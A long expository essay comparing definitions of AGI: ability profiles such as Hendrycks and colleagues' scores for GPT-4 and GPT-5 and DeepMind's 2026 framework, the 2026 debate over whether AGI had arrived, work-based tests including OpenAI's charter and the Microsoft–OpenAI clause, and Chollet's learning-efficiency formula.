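| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
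| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a story read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Choose the flat pattern that cannot fold into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
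| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 lost 43 points, including 10 in long-term storage, 7 in speed, and 6 each in working memory, retrieval and vision. In retrieval, it produced ideas fluently but scored zero for avoiding false statements. One question in that part is about the strategy that won Napoleon his South African campaign, although he never fought there. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, and 10 of those came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero.

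GPT-5's score of 57% is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and has released several stronger models since. In August 2026 the project's website, which Hendrycks and colleagues maintain, still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In September, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) still used GPT-5's results to represent the frontier in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. They left out vision and hearing and divided the other eight domains into fluid intelligence, which is reasoning about new problems, and crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge and skill. GPT-5 earned 47% of the fluid points and 66% of the crystallised ones. The researchers used these figures to calibrate a mathematical model and said that the figures were not a validated comparison of human and machine intelligence.

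The scale also stops at the level of a proficient adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later model that proved a famous conjecture would score no higher in that domain.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples, but they don't supply a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the answers, but two graders may give the same system different scores.

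GPT-5 scored zero for long-term storage, even though people were using it to work on long documents and large programs. They could do this because a model can hold a great deal of text in its context window, the text it can take in at once, and software can search a collection of documents and add what it finds. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area compensates for a weakness elsewhere. They argue that a long context window takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, so if an assistant's harness keeps reliable notes, they could give it a good memory score even though it has a crippling weakness under Hendrycks and colleagues' framework.

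### Averages and jagged profiles

Suppose a system scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth. Its ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is 90%. Its geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0% because one of the scores is 0%.

The table shows what happens to three possible summaries as the tenth domain improves and the other nine stay at 100%.

| Score in the tenth domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
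|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 1% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 50% |

The arithmetic mean lets excellent mathematics make up for having no memory. The geometric mean penalises a severe weakness, but it is too sensitive near zero, where a single percentage point in one domain can raise the total from 0% to 63%. It would also hide the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5 by giving both a score of 0%, because neither earned anything for long-term storage.

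Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but warn that a system with 90% overall and nothing for long-term storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, which is a reason to look at the lowest score. But how much a weakness matters depends on the task. Someone who forgets everything overnight can still translate a letter but could not run a project for a month. No formula for combining ten scores can account for this unless it depends on what the system is for. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total.

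A single score is more informative about people than about models because people who do well in one domain tend to do well in others. If a person averages 90% over ten domains, a zero in any of them would be surprising. Abilities also tend to rise together when researchers compare models with one another. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Ilić and Gignac (2024), who found that many abilities rise with the computing power used in a model's initial training. But a larger model that is better than a smaller one at everything may still be far ahead of people in one domain and far behind them in another. The total can therefore rank models and still be a poor guide to how any one of them compares with a person.

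### DeepMind's cognitive framework of 2026

Burnell and colleagues do not calculate a total score. Their framework, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine these basic ones.

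An evaluation would have three stages:

1. Examiners give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools.
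3. For each faculty, the examiners calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms. They publish the ten percentages as a profile and say how uncertain each one is.

The paper illustrates this with three hypothetical systems and reports no scores for real ones. Burnell and colleagues think existing benchmarks are inadequate and find large gaps in their coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. According to Kahn, DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the weakest existing tests.

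Social cognition covers reading other people's expressions and tone of voice, reasoning about what they believe and want, and acting according to social norms. It also covers cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception. Burnell and colleagues note that persuasion and deception could be harmful, but still count them as abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues have no separate social domain, but they assign 2 of their 100 points to theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes. One question is whether a shopper who picks up a sealed can is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. Other social abilities contribute to the scores for common sense and for recognising facial expressions.

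Kahn reports that a system must at least match the human median in all ten faculties to count as AGI under this framework. Burnell and colleagues write that such a system would probably perform well in many real-world settings, but they do not call it AGI. They are more definite that a system that lags behind people in any one faculty does not have the generality of human intelligence.

### Which people and which threshold

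Most people would fail a test that required at least median ability in every faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them (½ to the tenth power). Human abilities are related, so the true share is larger, but it must still be well below half.

The higher threshold has a similar problem. Burnell and colleagues write that a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties could match almost anyone in the sample. But 1% of people would still do better in each faculty, so the share who beat the system in at least one faculty could range from 1% of the sample, if they were the same people every time, to 10%, if they were different people each time.

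DeepMind's standard changed between its two papers, although Legg, Morris and Allan Dafoe worked on both. The 2023 paper compared systems with people who already had the skill, and required a system to reach the threshold on most tasks. The 2026 paper compares systems with a broad sample of adults, but counts a weakness in even one faculty against them. A model that writes better than the average adult but worse than the average fluent writer therefore does better under the new framework, while a model with a single severe weakness does worse. Under a third standard, from Hendrycks and colleagues, a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every domain tested, which they note is more than having a college degree. Burnell and colleagues object that earlier frameworks, including this one, lacked robust comparisons with human performance.

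A definition of general intelligence that requires every ability would exclude people who lack one. A blind adult could not earn the 10 points for visual processing or the 4 for visual working memory, so their maximum score would be 86%. Yet nobody would conclude that blind people lack general intelligence. In a discussion on the philosophy site Daily Nous, David Duffy compares language models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory, and does not think that such deficits remove general intelligence. These cases count against requiring all ten domains. But a machine with the same gap isn't necessarily equivalent to the person, who usually has many other abilities that the machine may lack.

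*Human ≠ AGI (2020)* argues that human-level ability is too low a standard for AGI. It reserves the term for a system that could learn anything that any other agent could efficiently learn. There are presumably things no human can learn, so humans are not general in this sense, and a machine limited to human abilities would be human-level AI but not AGI. This definition is consistent, but it describes a different and much more demanding goal. People would still need to determine whether a machine has reached human level, whatever they call that level.

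### Human tests on machines

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and a test may have it for people but not for machines. Repeating a list of digits is a reasonable test of human working memory because most people start to fail after seven or so. An ordinary computer can store a million digits, so its perfect score would reveal almost nothing about its intelligence. Morris and colleagues warned that many traditional tests may have this problem and may also have little to do with real tasks.

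Another difficulty is that a model may have seen a hard question, or a similar one, many times in its training data, while a person has usually had to work out the answer. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions or using similar but distinct ones. Tools can also change what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues point out that if a system is allowed to search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers.

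Reasoning is an especially awkward case for them. They want to judge what a system accomplishes and remain neutral about how. But they also write that automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning, which is a condition on how the system gets its answers. An examiner can partly avoid the problem by using unfamiliar puzzles that memorised patterns are unlikely to solve. If a system solved every such puzzle by very sophisticated pattern matching, though, the two parts of their approach would lead to different conclusions about whether it could reason.

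*What General Intelligence Requires (2026)* objects more broadly that better benchmark results do not show that a model meets the structural requirements for general intelligence, because the available benchmarks do not assess all of them. Under an ability-based definition, a missing structure matters only if it eventually causes a model to fail at something people can do, and a better test could reveal that failure.

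### Bodies and physical skills

All three frameworks focus mainly on cognitive abilities, but they differ on what counts. Morris and colleagues say that physical skills make a system more general but are not necessary for AGI. They also say a system may need a body to learn some of what it must know about the world. In that case, one route to AGI would involve a body, but the definition still wouldn't require one.

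Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". They include reaction time and control of a mouse pointer, though both seem to depend partly on actuators and sensors. Burnell and colleagues go further and include control of a body or robot in their generation category. They leave touch and smell out of the detailed taxonomy for now, and accept that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

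A definition of cognitive ability can reasonably exclude physical strength and dexterity, since a person who becomes paralysed does not become less intelligent. The boundary is less clear for a task such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, where much of the difficulty lies in noticing what is there, planning, and recovering from mistakes. An examiner could test those skills in a simulation, but would then have to show that success there carries over to a real kitchen.

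### The argument that AGI had arrived by February 2026

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They argued that large language models already had general intelligence. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they began with a common informal definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". The argument runs roughly as follows:

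1. Individual people have general intelligence, although nobody knows everything or is good at every task.
2. We recognise this intelligence from what people say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. Current language models provide behavioural evidence that is at least as strong as the evidence we accept from people.
4. It would be unfair to demand more of a machine than of a person.
5. Therefore these models have general intelligence.

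Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California, says the evidence comes in three tiers. The first requires ordinary literacy and adequate conversation. In a Turing test at UC San Diego, judges who had to tell a person from a machine by text took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers and that very few people reach the third.

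Several critics replied that the definition had shifted during the argument. Daniel Story pointed out at Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues first define AGI by what humans can do, and then dismiss the demand for a body as an anthropocentric bias. If some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body, their own definition seems to include those tasks. They could reply that "almost" allows exceptions, but they would then need to explain which ones are acceptable. *Turing cycles (2026)* objects that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as though the two were the same.

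In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says the claim that AGI has arrived depends on changing the term's historical meaning. The term has had several meanings from the start, so history alone cannot settle the matter. He also objects that success on individual, often well-known tasks is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. Marcus also co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, which relies entirely on tasks, so presumably he does not object to using tasks as evidence if they cover enough abilities.

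The philosopher Tim Maudlin disputed the second step, again using the example of a gigantic look-up table, which could in principle give all the right answers in a typed conversation without being intelligent. We infer intelligence from other people's behaviour because we have good reason to think they produce it in roughly the way we do. Maudlin compares this to buying an apple, where a quick look is normally enough to tell that it grew on a tree, but not if we know that many people have been making convincing imitations. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, likewise traces the claim to functionalism, a theory of mind on which anything that consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent.

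Maudlin is right that knowing how a system works can affect what we should infer from its behaviour. But when another commenter asked whether any level of performance would persuade him, he said that output alone never could. On this view, intelligence requires more than ability, and he would presumably reject all three frameworks as definitions of it. His argument is a reason not to call the models intelligent in his sense, but it does not settle whether they can do what people can do.

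The third step has a different weakness, which matters even to someone who defines AGI purely by ability. Human abilities occur together, so when a person wins an olympiad medal, we can safely assume that they also remember last week, learn from their mistakes and can find their way around a building. A model with a jagged profile may win the medal without having these other abilities. GPT-5, for example, had full marks in mathematics and none in long-term memory storage. A medal is therefore weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a person, and asking for additional tests of the model is not a double standard.

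In response to objections about particular weaknesses, Chen and colleagues said that people also have false memories and cognitive biases, so a language model that sometimes makes things up could still have general intelligence. A commenter at Daily Nous replied that a human expert can usually say roughly where their knowledge runs out, whereas a language model's errors are unpredictable. Examiners can test whether a model recognizes the limits of its knowledge, since Burnell and colleagues include well-calibrated confidence under metacognition.

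On autonomy, Chen and colleagues compared the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked but could still count as intelligent. Will Conner objected that general intelligence may require a system to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. The oracle is a good counterexample if "general intelligence" means being able to answer any question. It is less convincing under Chen and colleagues' initial definition, because the cognitive tasks people do include setting and revising goals, which Burnell and colleagues list under executive functions.

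Chen and colleagues also dismissed the objection that models need far more data than children do. They argued that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This is correct if AGI means having certain abilities. Elisa Freschi replied that the disparity in data suggests a child recognises patterns while a model succeeds through sheer quantity. If intelligence is defined by how efficiently a system learns, a test should measure the difference between one year and ten.

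## AGI as the ability to do human work

Some definitions of AGI judge a system mainly by whether it can do human work, rather than by how long it took to learn or how it scores on tests of abilities such as working memory. They replace the list of mental abilities with a list of jobs or an amount of money. OpenAI's definition is the best known, and for almost seven years the rights to the company's technology depended partly on whether it had built AGI.

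### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". A program would pass if it could do the jobs that people ordinarily do. In a passage that the Foresight Institute reproduces, he wrote that researchers could measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines performed acceptably.

Nilsson took his examples from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs, and used them again in the lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008). His sample of 22 includes paralegal, financial examiner, marriage counsellor, roofer's helper, dishwasher and home health aide. At least eight of the 22 consist mainly of physical work, so a program without a body could do at most 14, or 64%. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult. He replied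 that human-level AI could hardly mean anything less, since "humans do all of those things."

No one person does all of them, though. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies advanced AI, suggests testing for this ability with a fixed list of jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence. It concedes that this is a bit unfair, since it compares the machine with the whole workforce and probably nobody could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. But many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them given a lifetime to train for each, and a machine that never slept or forgot could presumably train much faster.

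Nilsson also relaxed the test. He first required programs to perform the jobs, but then decided that being able to automate them was enough, whether or not anyone did. One of his reasons was that many of today's jobs will disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. The change also allows for jobs that people keep for reasons unrelated to what machines can do. For example, a hotel may employ a human receptionist because guests like to see one.

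The remaining weakness is that engineers often automate a job by changing it. Nilsson's list includes "dishwasher", but dishwashing machines have done much of that job for decades with no intelligence. MIRI's example is Google's driverless car, which relied on very precise maps of almost every road in the country. A machine may therefore need much less general intelligence than a person to do the same job. A long and varied list somewhat reduces this problem, because engineers would have to find a separate shortcut for each job.

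### OpenAI's charter

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI also promised in the charter that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Whether the promise applies therefore depends on what the definition covers.

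The charter does not limit the work to cognitive tasks, although some later summaries do. Fortune (2025), for example, described the definition as doing most economically valuable "cognitive tasks" at least as well as a human. That is much easier to satisfy because it excludes physical work and only requires matching human performance. The charter's "outperform" is also stricter than Nilsson's "acceptably", but the charter doesn't specify which humans the system must outperform, or at what cost. A system that drafts better contracts than a lawyer might still be too expensive for anyone to use.

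Whether a system can do "most" work depends on how we measure work. In an economy with 60 hours of cleaning and care work at $15 an hour and 40 hours of office work at $45 an hour, a system that outperformed people at all the office work and none of the rest would cover 40% of the hours but 67% of the wages ($1,800 of $2,700). It would therefore be AGI if we count wages but not if we count hours. If we count tasks, the answer depends on how finely we divide each job. Counting wages also leaves out unpaid work that has economic value, such as looking after one's own children.

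Automation can also change the answer, because the price of office work will probably fall once machines do it cheaply. If it falls from $45 to $5 an hour, office work makes up only $200 of a total of $1,100, and the system's share drops from 67% to 18% although its abilities have not changed. A fixed list of jobs and wages from 2018 would prevent this, but the jobs on it would gradually become obsolete.

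The word "autonomous" excludes tools. A spreadsheet outperforms any bookkeeper at addition, but a person has to decide what to add. To be highly autonomous, a system would presumably have to notice what needs doing, ask for missing information and correct its own mistakes, though OpenAI does not say how much supervision it would allow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition with less emphasis on autonomy. The report, which language models mostly drafted and people checked, was written for the RAND Corporation. It points out that a system could satisfy an economic definition without pursuing goals independently, the behavior that raises many of the safety concerns.

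Finally, the charter uses the plural "systems", so a large collection of specialised machines might qualify together even if none of them was general. MIRI imagined combining many narrow programs into a "Kludge AI" and argued that the result would not have general intelligence, because it might be unable to apply what it learned in one domain to another.

A system that outperformed people at everything would not necessarily put them all out of work. The Foresight Institute cites the law of comparative advantage, under which two parties can usually both gain from trade even if one is better at every task. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary is still better off spending her time operating. So people still having jobs wouldn't prove that AGI hasn't arrived. But those jobs may not pay enough to live on. The economist Robin Hanson, whom the Foresight Institute quotes, describes a scenario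 in which machines do almost all jobs for less than a human subsistence wage.

### High-level machine intelligence

Surveys of AI researchers often ask about "high-level machine intelligence" instead of AGI. Sarma and colleagues describe it in two ways. In one, machines outperform humans at every task. In the other, they can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A machine that matched the typical plumber, lawyer and nurse, and the typical worker in most other professions, would satisfy the second description and fail the first. (The "typical human" here is presumably a typical member of the profession, since a typical member of the public cannot do surgery at all.)

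In a 2023 survey, the median estimate for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. The median for "full automation of labour" was 2116. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation also requires economic deployment, but elsewhere they use the 69-year gap to show how much the wording of a question matters. The wording probably explains much of the gap. Machines that could outperform people at every task would already be able to do every job, so a difference in ability could not explain it. Both estimates predate the large advances of 2024 to 2026, and they are more useful as evidence about definitions than as forecasts.

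### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. To pay for computing power, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI itself, so the two companies needed a way to tell when OpenAI had built it. The software developer Simon Willison traced the clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). It went through several versions:

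| Version | What AGI depended on | Who would have decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's non-profit board |
| 2023, as reported in 2024 | The ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | A contractual definition that the announcement did not give | OpenAI, subject to an independent expert panel |
| April 2026 | The companies removed the clause | Nobody |

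The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The charter's wording is almost the same, but in the plural. A collection of separate specialised machines would therefore qualify less easily under the contract than under the charter, although engineers could perhaps bundle them and call the result one system.

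The $100 billion figure comes from a December 2024 report by the technology publication The Information. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled. According to The Decoder's summary of the same report, the systems also had to be able to outperform people at most commercially valuable work. In both accounts, the figure was based on what OpenAI owed its investors rather than on a theory of intelligence.

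The amount OpenAI owed could also grow. In a January 2023 memo, Microsoft put its target return at $92 billion on a $13 billion investment, California Insider reported from the trial. The target was to rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it, which would more than double it in under four years. If the threshold for AGI rose with the investors' entitlements, a system that qualified as AGI in one year could have fallen short of the threshold a few years later.

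Kahn judged in March 2026 that OpenAI was nowhere near the reported profit threshold. OpenAI had reportedly told investors that it took in $13 billion in 2025, used up $8 billion in cash and did not expect to break even until 2030. But the reported condition was the ability to generate profits, so OpenAI could have argued that a system met it long before the money arrived. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone would have decided whether that argument was right. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

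The agreement that OpenAI announced in October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. It also reduced the consequences of such a declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models that came after AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would keep its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers until AGI. In a joint statement in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged, but they again did not give the definition.

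Two months later OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the clause. OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud had prompted the new negotiations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Microsoft kept its licence until 2032 but gave up exclusivity "in return for certainty", according to a person familiar with its position quoted in The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030, up to a cap, and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to OpenAI's April 2026 announcement, which does not mention AGI. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) notes that there is no longer a panel or any duty to announce AGI.

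The two companies had a great deal of money at stake and good reason to want a workable test. They tried to define AGI by a sentence, then by a sum of money, then by a panel's judgment, and finally chose fixed dates instead. This suggests that the charter's wording is too loose for anyone who has to act on it against an unwilling partner. It doesn't prove that a work-based definition is meaningless, because the companies also had commercial reasons to renegotiate.

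### Huang's billion-dollar company

In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had already arrived. The criterion came from his interviewer, the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to $1 billion in value. Fridman suggested five to 20 years. "I think it's now," Huang answered, according to Kahn. Huang added that Fridman had said a billion but not "forever", so the company would not have to stay that valuable.

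This criterion is specific, but it tests rather little. A company's value is what investors will pay for it, which can be briefly high in a boom. If a million AI agents each launched an app, one might catch on by luck even if the average agent was hopeless at business, and the criterion as Huang accepted it does not limit the number of attempts. Most people will never build a billion-dollar company, so a system could have every ability of an ordinary adult and still not meet the criterion.

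Later in the same conversation, Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". He was conceding limits on how long and how well the agents can run a business. His estimate is weaker evidence that they fall short of human level, since hardly any people could have built Nvidia either.

### Measurements on paid work

Researchers can test AI models' ability to do human work more directly by giving them tasks from real jobs. One continuing evaluation uses more than 3,000 tasks that a language model can attempt in text, taken from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. People who do these jobs have made more than 17,000 assessments. On tasks that take a person three to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. The improvement was fairly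 even across many kinds of task, with little sign of sudden jumps.

Another measure is the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR calculates mainly from software tasks. It is how long a human would take to do tasks that a model completes successfully 50% of the time. Sarma and colleagues report that METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours in December 2025. Much stronger models have come out since both sets of results, so current systems very likely do better.

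Neither measurement can show whether a system meets the charter's definition. The O*NET tasks exclude the dishwasher's and the roofer's work, and a success rate doesn't compare the system with people, who also make mistakes. Jobs are also more than separate tasks. About ten tasks of this length fill a working week, and a system with a 65% chance of succeeding at each has only about a 1% chance of completing all ten without a failure (0.65 to the tenth power). The real figure could be higher if the system can notice and repair its mistakes, or lower if one early mistake spoils everything after it, and researchers would have to test whole jobs to find out which.

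### Ability, adoption and profit

The main advantage of defining AGI by work is that it measures something people care about. A government that wants to know how many workers may need new jobs will learn more from Nilsson's fraction of jobs that machines can do than from a profile of ten mental faculties. The definition can also be applied without settling whether a model truly reasons, because only the quality of its work counts.

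However, the effects of a technology depend on much more than what it can do. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability exists, people deploy it widely, and society changes measurably. Productivity across American manufacturing took two to four decades to rise after factories began to adopt electricity. Software can spread much faster, as ChatGPT did when it reached 100 million users in two months. But law, regulation or a company's own strategy may still keep a powerful system out of general use. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

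Profit is even less closely tied to ability. Suppose two companies have equally capable systems. Competition may push their prices down until neither earns much, but if one company goes bankrupt, the other can raise its prices and perhaps earn $100 billion. Under the threshold reported for 2023, its system could then count as AGI even though its abilities hadn't changed. A law that required a human signature on every contract and prescription could reduce a system's profit enough that it no longer counted as AGI. A definition of intelligence that depends on such events would be hard to defend, and one based on a company's market value has the same problem.

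The objection is weaker against Nilsson's relaxed test and the charter, because both are about what systems can do, whether or not anyone buys them. The charter still relies on the economy to determine which work counts, so prices can affect whether a system qualifies, but a rival's bankruptcy would not make the system better at the work.

An AI's ability to do human work is also an incomplete guide to its effects on the world. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI could become dangerous in cybersecurity, biology or persuasion before it is AGI under any definition. People who care mainly about AI's overall effect sometimes use the term "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This term avoids the question of which jobs to count, but nobody could be sure that a system qualified until the change was under way.

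A list of jobs also leaves out people's ability to learn jobs that did not exist when they left school, which employers value. A system trained separately for each of the 1,500 jobs in Nilsson's source would pass his test, but it might still be useless at a new job that most people could pick up in a few weeks.

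## AGI as efficiency in learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, defines a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency. This is how much new skill the system gains relative to its priors (the knowledge built into it) and its experience, allowing for how far the tasks differ from what it has practised. A list of mastered jobs cannot measure this ability, which is needed to pick up an unfamiliar job in a few weeks.

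### Chollet's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system may be skilled at a task because it learns well, because its developers built in the answers, or because it practised on an enormous amount of data.
2. Developers who choose a task in advance can therefore "buy" almost any level of skill at it with enough knowledge or data.
3. So skill at a task does not by itself show intelligence.
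4. Better evidence comes from tasks that neither the system nor its developers prepared for, where it has to gain the skill from limited experience.
5. The less knowledge and experience a system needs to gain a given skill, the more intelligent it is.
6. No system learns everything equally well, so a measurement must specify a range of tasks. For comparisons with people, that should be the range of tasks people can learn.

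Chess shows why the early steps are plausible. People who play chess very well had to learn it with a general-purpose brain and limited time, so their skill is evidence of how they learn, whereas Deep Blue's engineers could give it chess knowledge and special hardware directly. Chollet has since compared skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* (2025). He associates the emphasis on skill with Marvin Minsky and the emphasis on unfamiliar problems with John McCarthy, both of whom signed the Dartmouth proposal.

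Chollet agrees with LeCun that human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points by eye but poor at finding the longest one, although the two problems are much alike for a computer.

The fifth step is the most doubtful. The earlier ones show that skill is weak evidence of intelligence, but it doesn't follow that intelligence consists only of learning efficiently. A retired judge who learns slowly but knows a lot may handle a hard case better than a quick student, and many people would call that intelligence too. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, accepts that skill-acquisition efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. He also put the definition to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who asked what real-world phenomenon it was supposed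 to capture. One answer is fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* separates this ability from accumulated knowledge, while Hendrycks and colleagues give points for both.

### The formula

Chollet's formula, in slightly simplified notation, is:

I = average over T of [ ω · θ · Σ ( p · GD / (P + E) ) ]

- T is a task, and the average covers every task in the chosen range.
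- θ (theta) is the level of skill that the system has to reach on the task.
- ω (omega) is a weight for how much the examiner values skill at that task. It also makes tasks with different scoring scales comparable.
- Σ is a sum over curricula, the possible courses of training that would bring the system to the required level. Each curriculum counts in proportion to its probability, p. Without this step, a system that happened to get an excellent teacher could look more intelligent than it is.
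- GD is generalization difficulty, from 0 to 1. It is the share of the solution that someone would still have to work out if they had the best solution to the training examples and everything the system knew at the start.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already contains before training. It also runs from 0 to 1.
- E is experience, the relevant new information that the system receives during training, relative to the length of the solution.

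Suppose a robot learns to cook in one kitchen. If the test takes place in the same kitchen, the best solution to its training also solves the test, so the difficulty is 0. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot has more left to work out.

In the formula, experience includes only information the system has not yet absorbed, rather than all the data it receives. Repeating a fact adds nothing once the system has absorbed it. If the system fails to absorb the fact, each repetition adds to its experience again, so slow learners get lower scores.

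Built-in knowledge lowers the score by increasing the priors and reducing the difficulty. A system that starts with the complete solution has a difficulty of 0 and scores 0 on that task, however well it performs. This follows from Chollet's aim, but it means that the formula can't be used to choose the best system for a job.

### How pretraining can reverse a ranking

A simpler version of the formula just divides difficulty by the sum of priors and experience, both measured in arbitrary units. Suppose two systems learn the same game to the same standard, and the game's difficulty is 0.6 for both.

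| System | Priors | Experience | Difficulty / (priors + experience) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50 | 0.01 |
| B | 10 | 590 | 0.001 |
| A, with pretraining counted | 1,010 | 50 | about 0.0006 |

A is a language model, and before it encountered the game, its developers trained it on a vast collection of text, a first stage called pretraining. If we ignore pretraining, A seems ten times as intelligent as B. But if pretraining gave A 1,000 units of information relevant to the game and we count them as priors, A falls below B. The ranking depends on how much of the pretraining we count, and the two systems tie at 540 units.

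In the full formula, the value for priors cannot exceed 1, because a system cannot contain more than the whole solution, but relevant pretraining would also reduce the difficulty. If we count pretraining as experience instead, its value has no upper limit, and each exposure would count against a model that had to see the same pattern thousands of times.

ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, defines prior knowledge as whatever a system knows about the subject of a task before it encounters the task. Relevant pretraining therefore counts as prior knowledge, but it is hard to decide which pretraining is relevant. For example, millions of pages of case law contain nothing about a puzzle made of coloured squares, but a model may have learned something about symmetry or counting from the rest of its training text.

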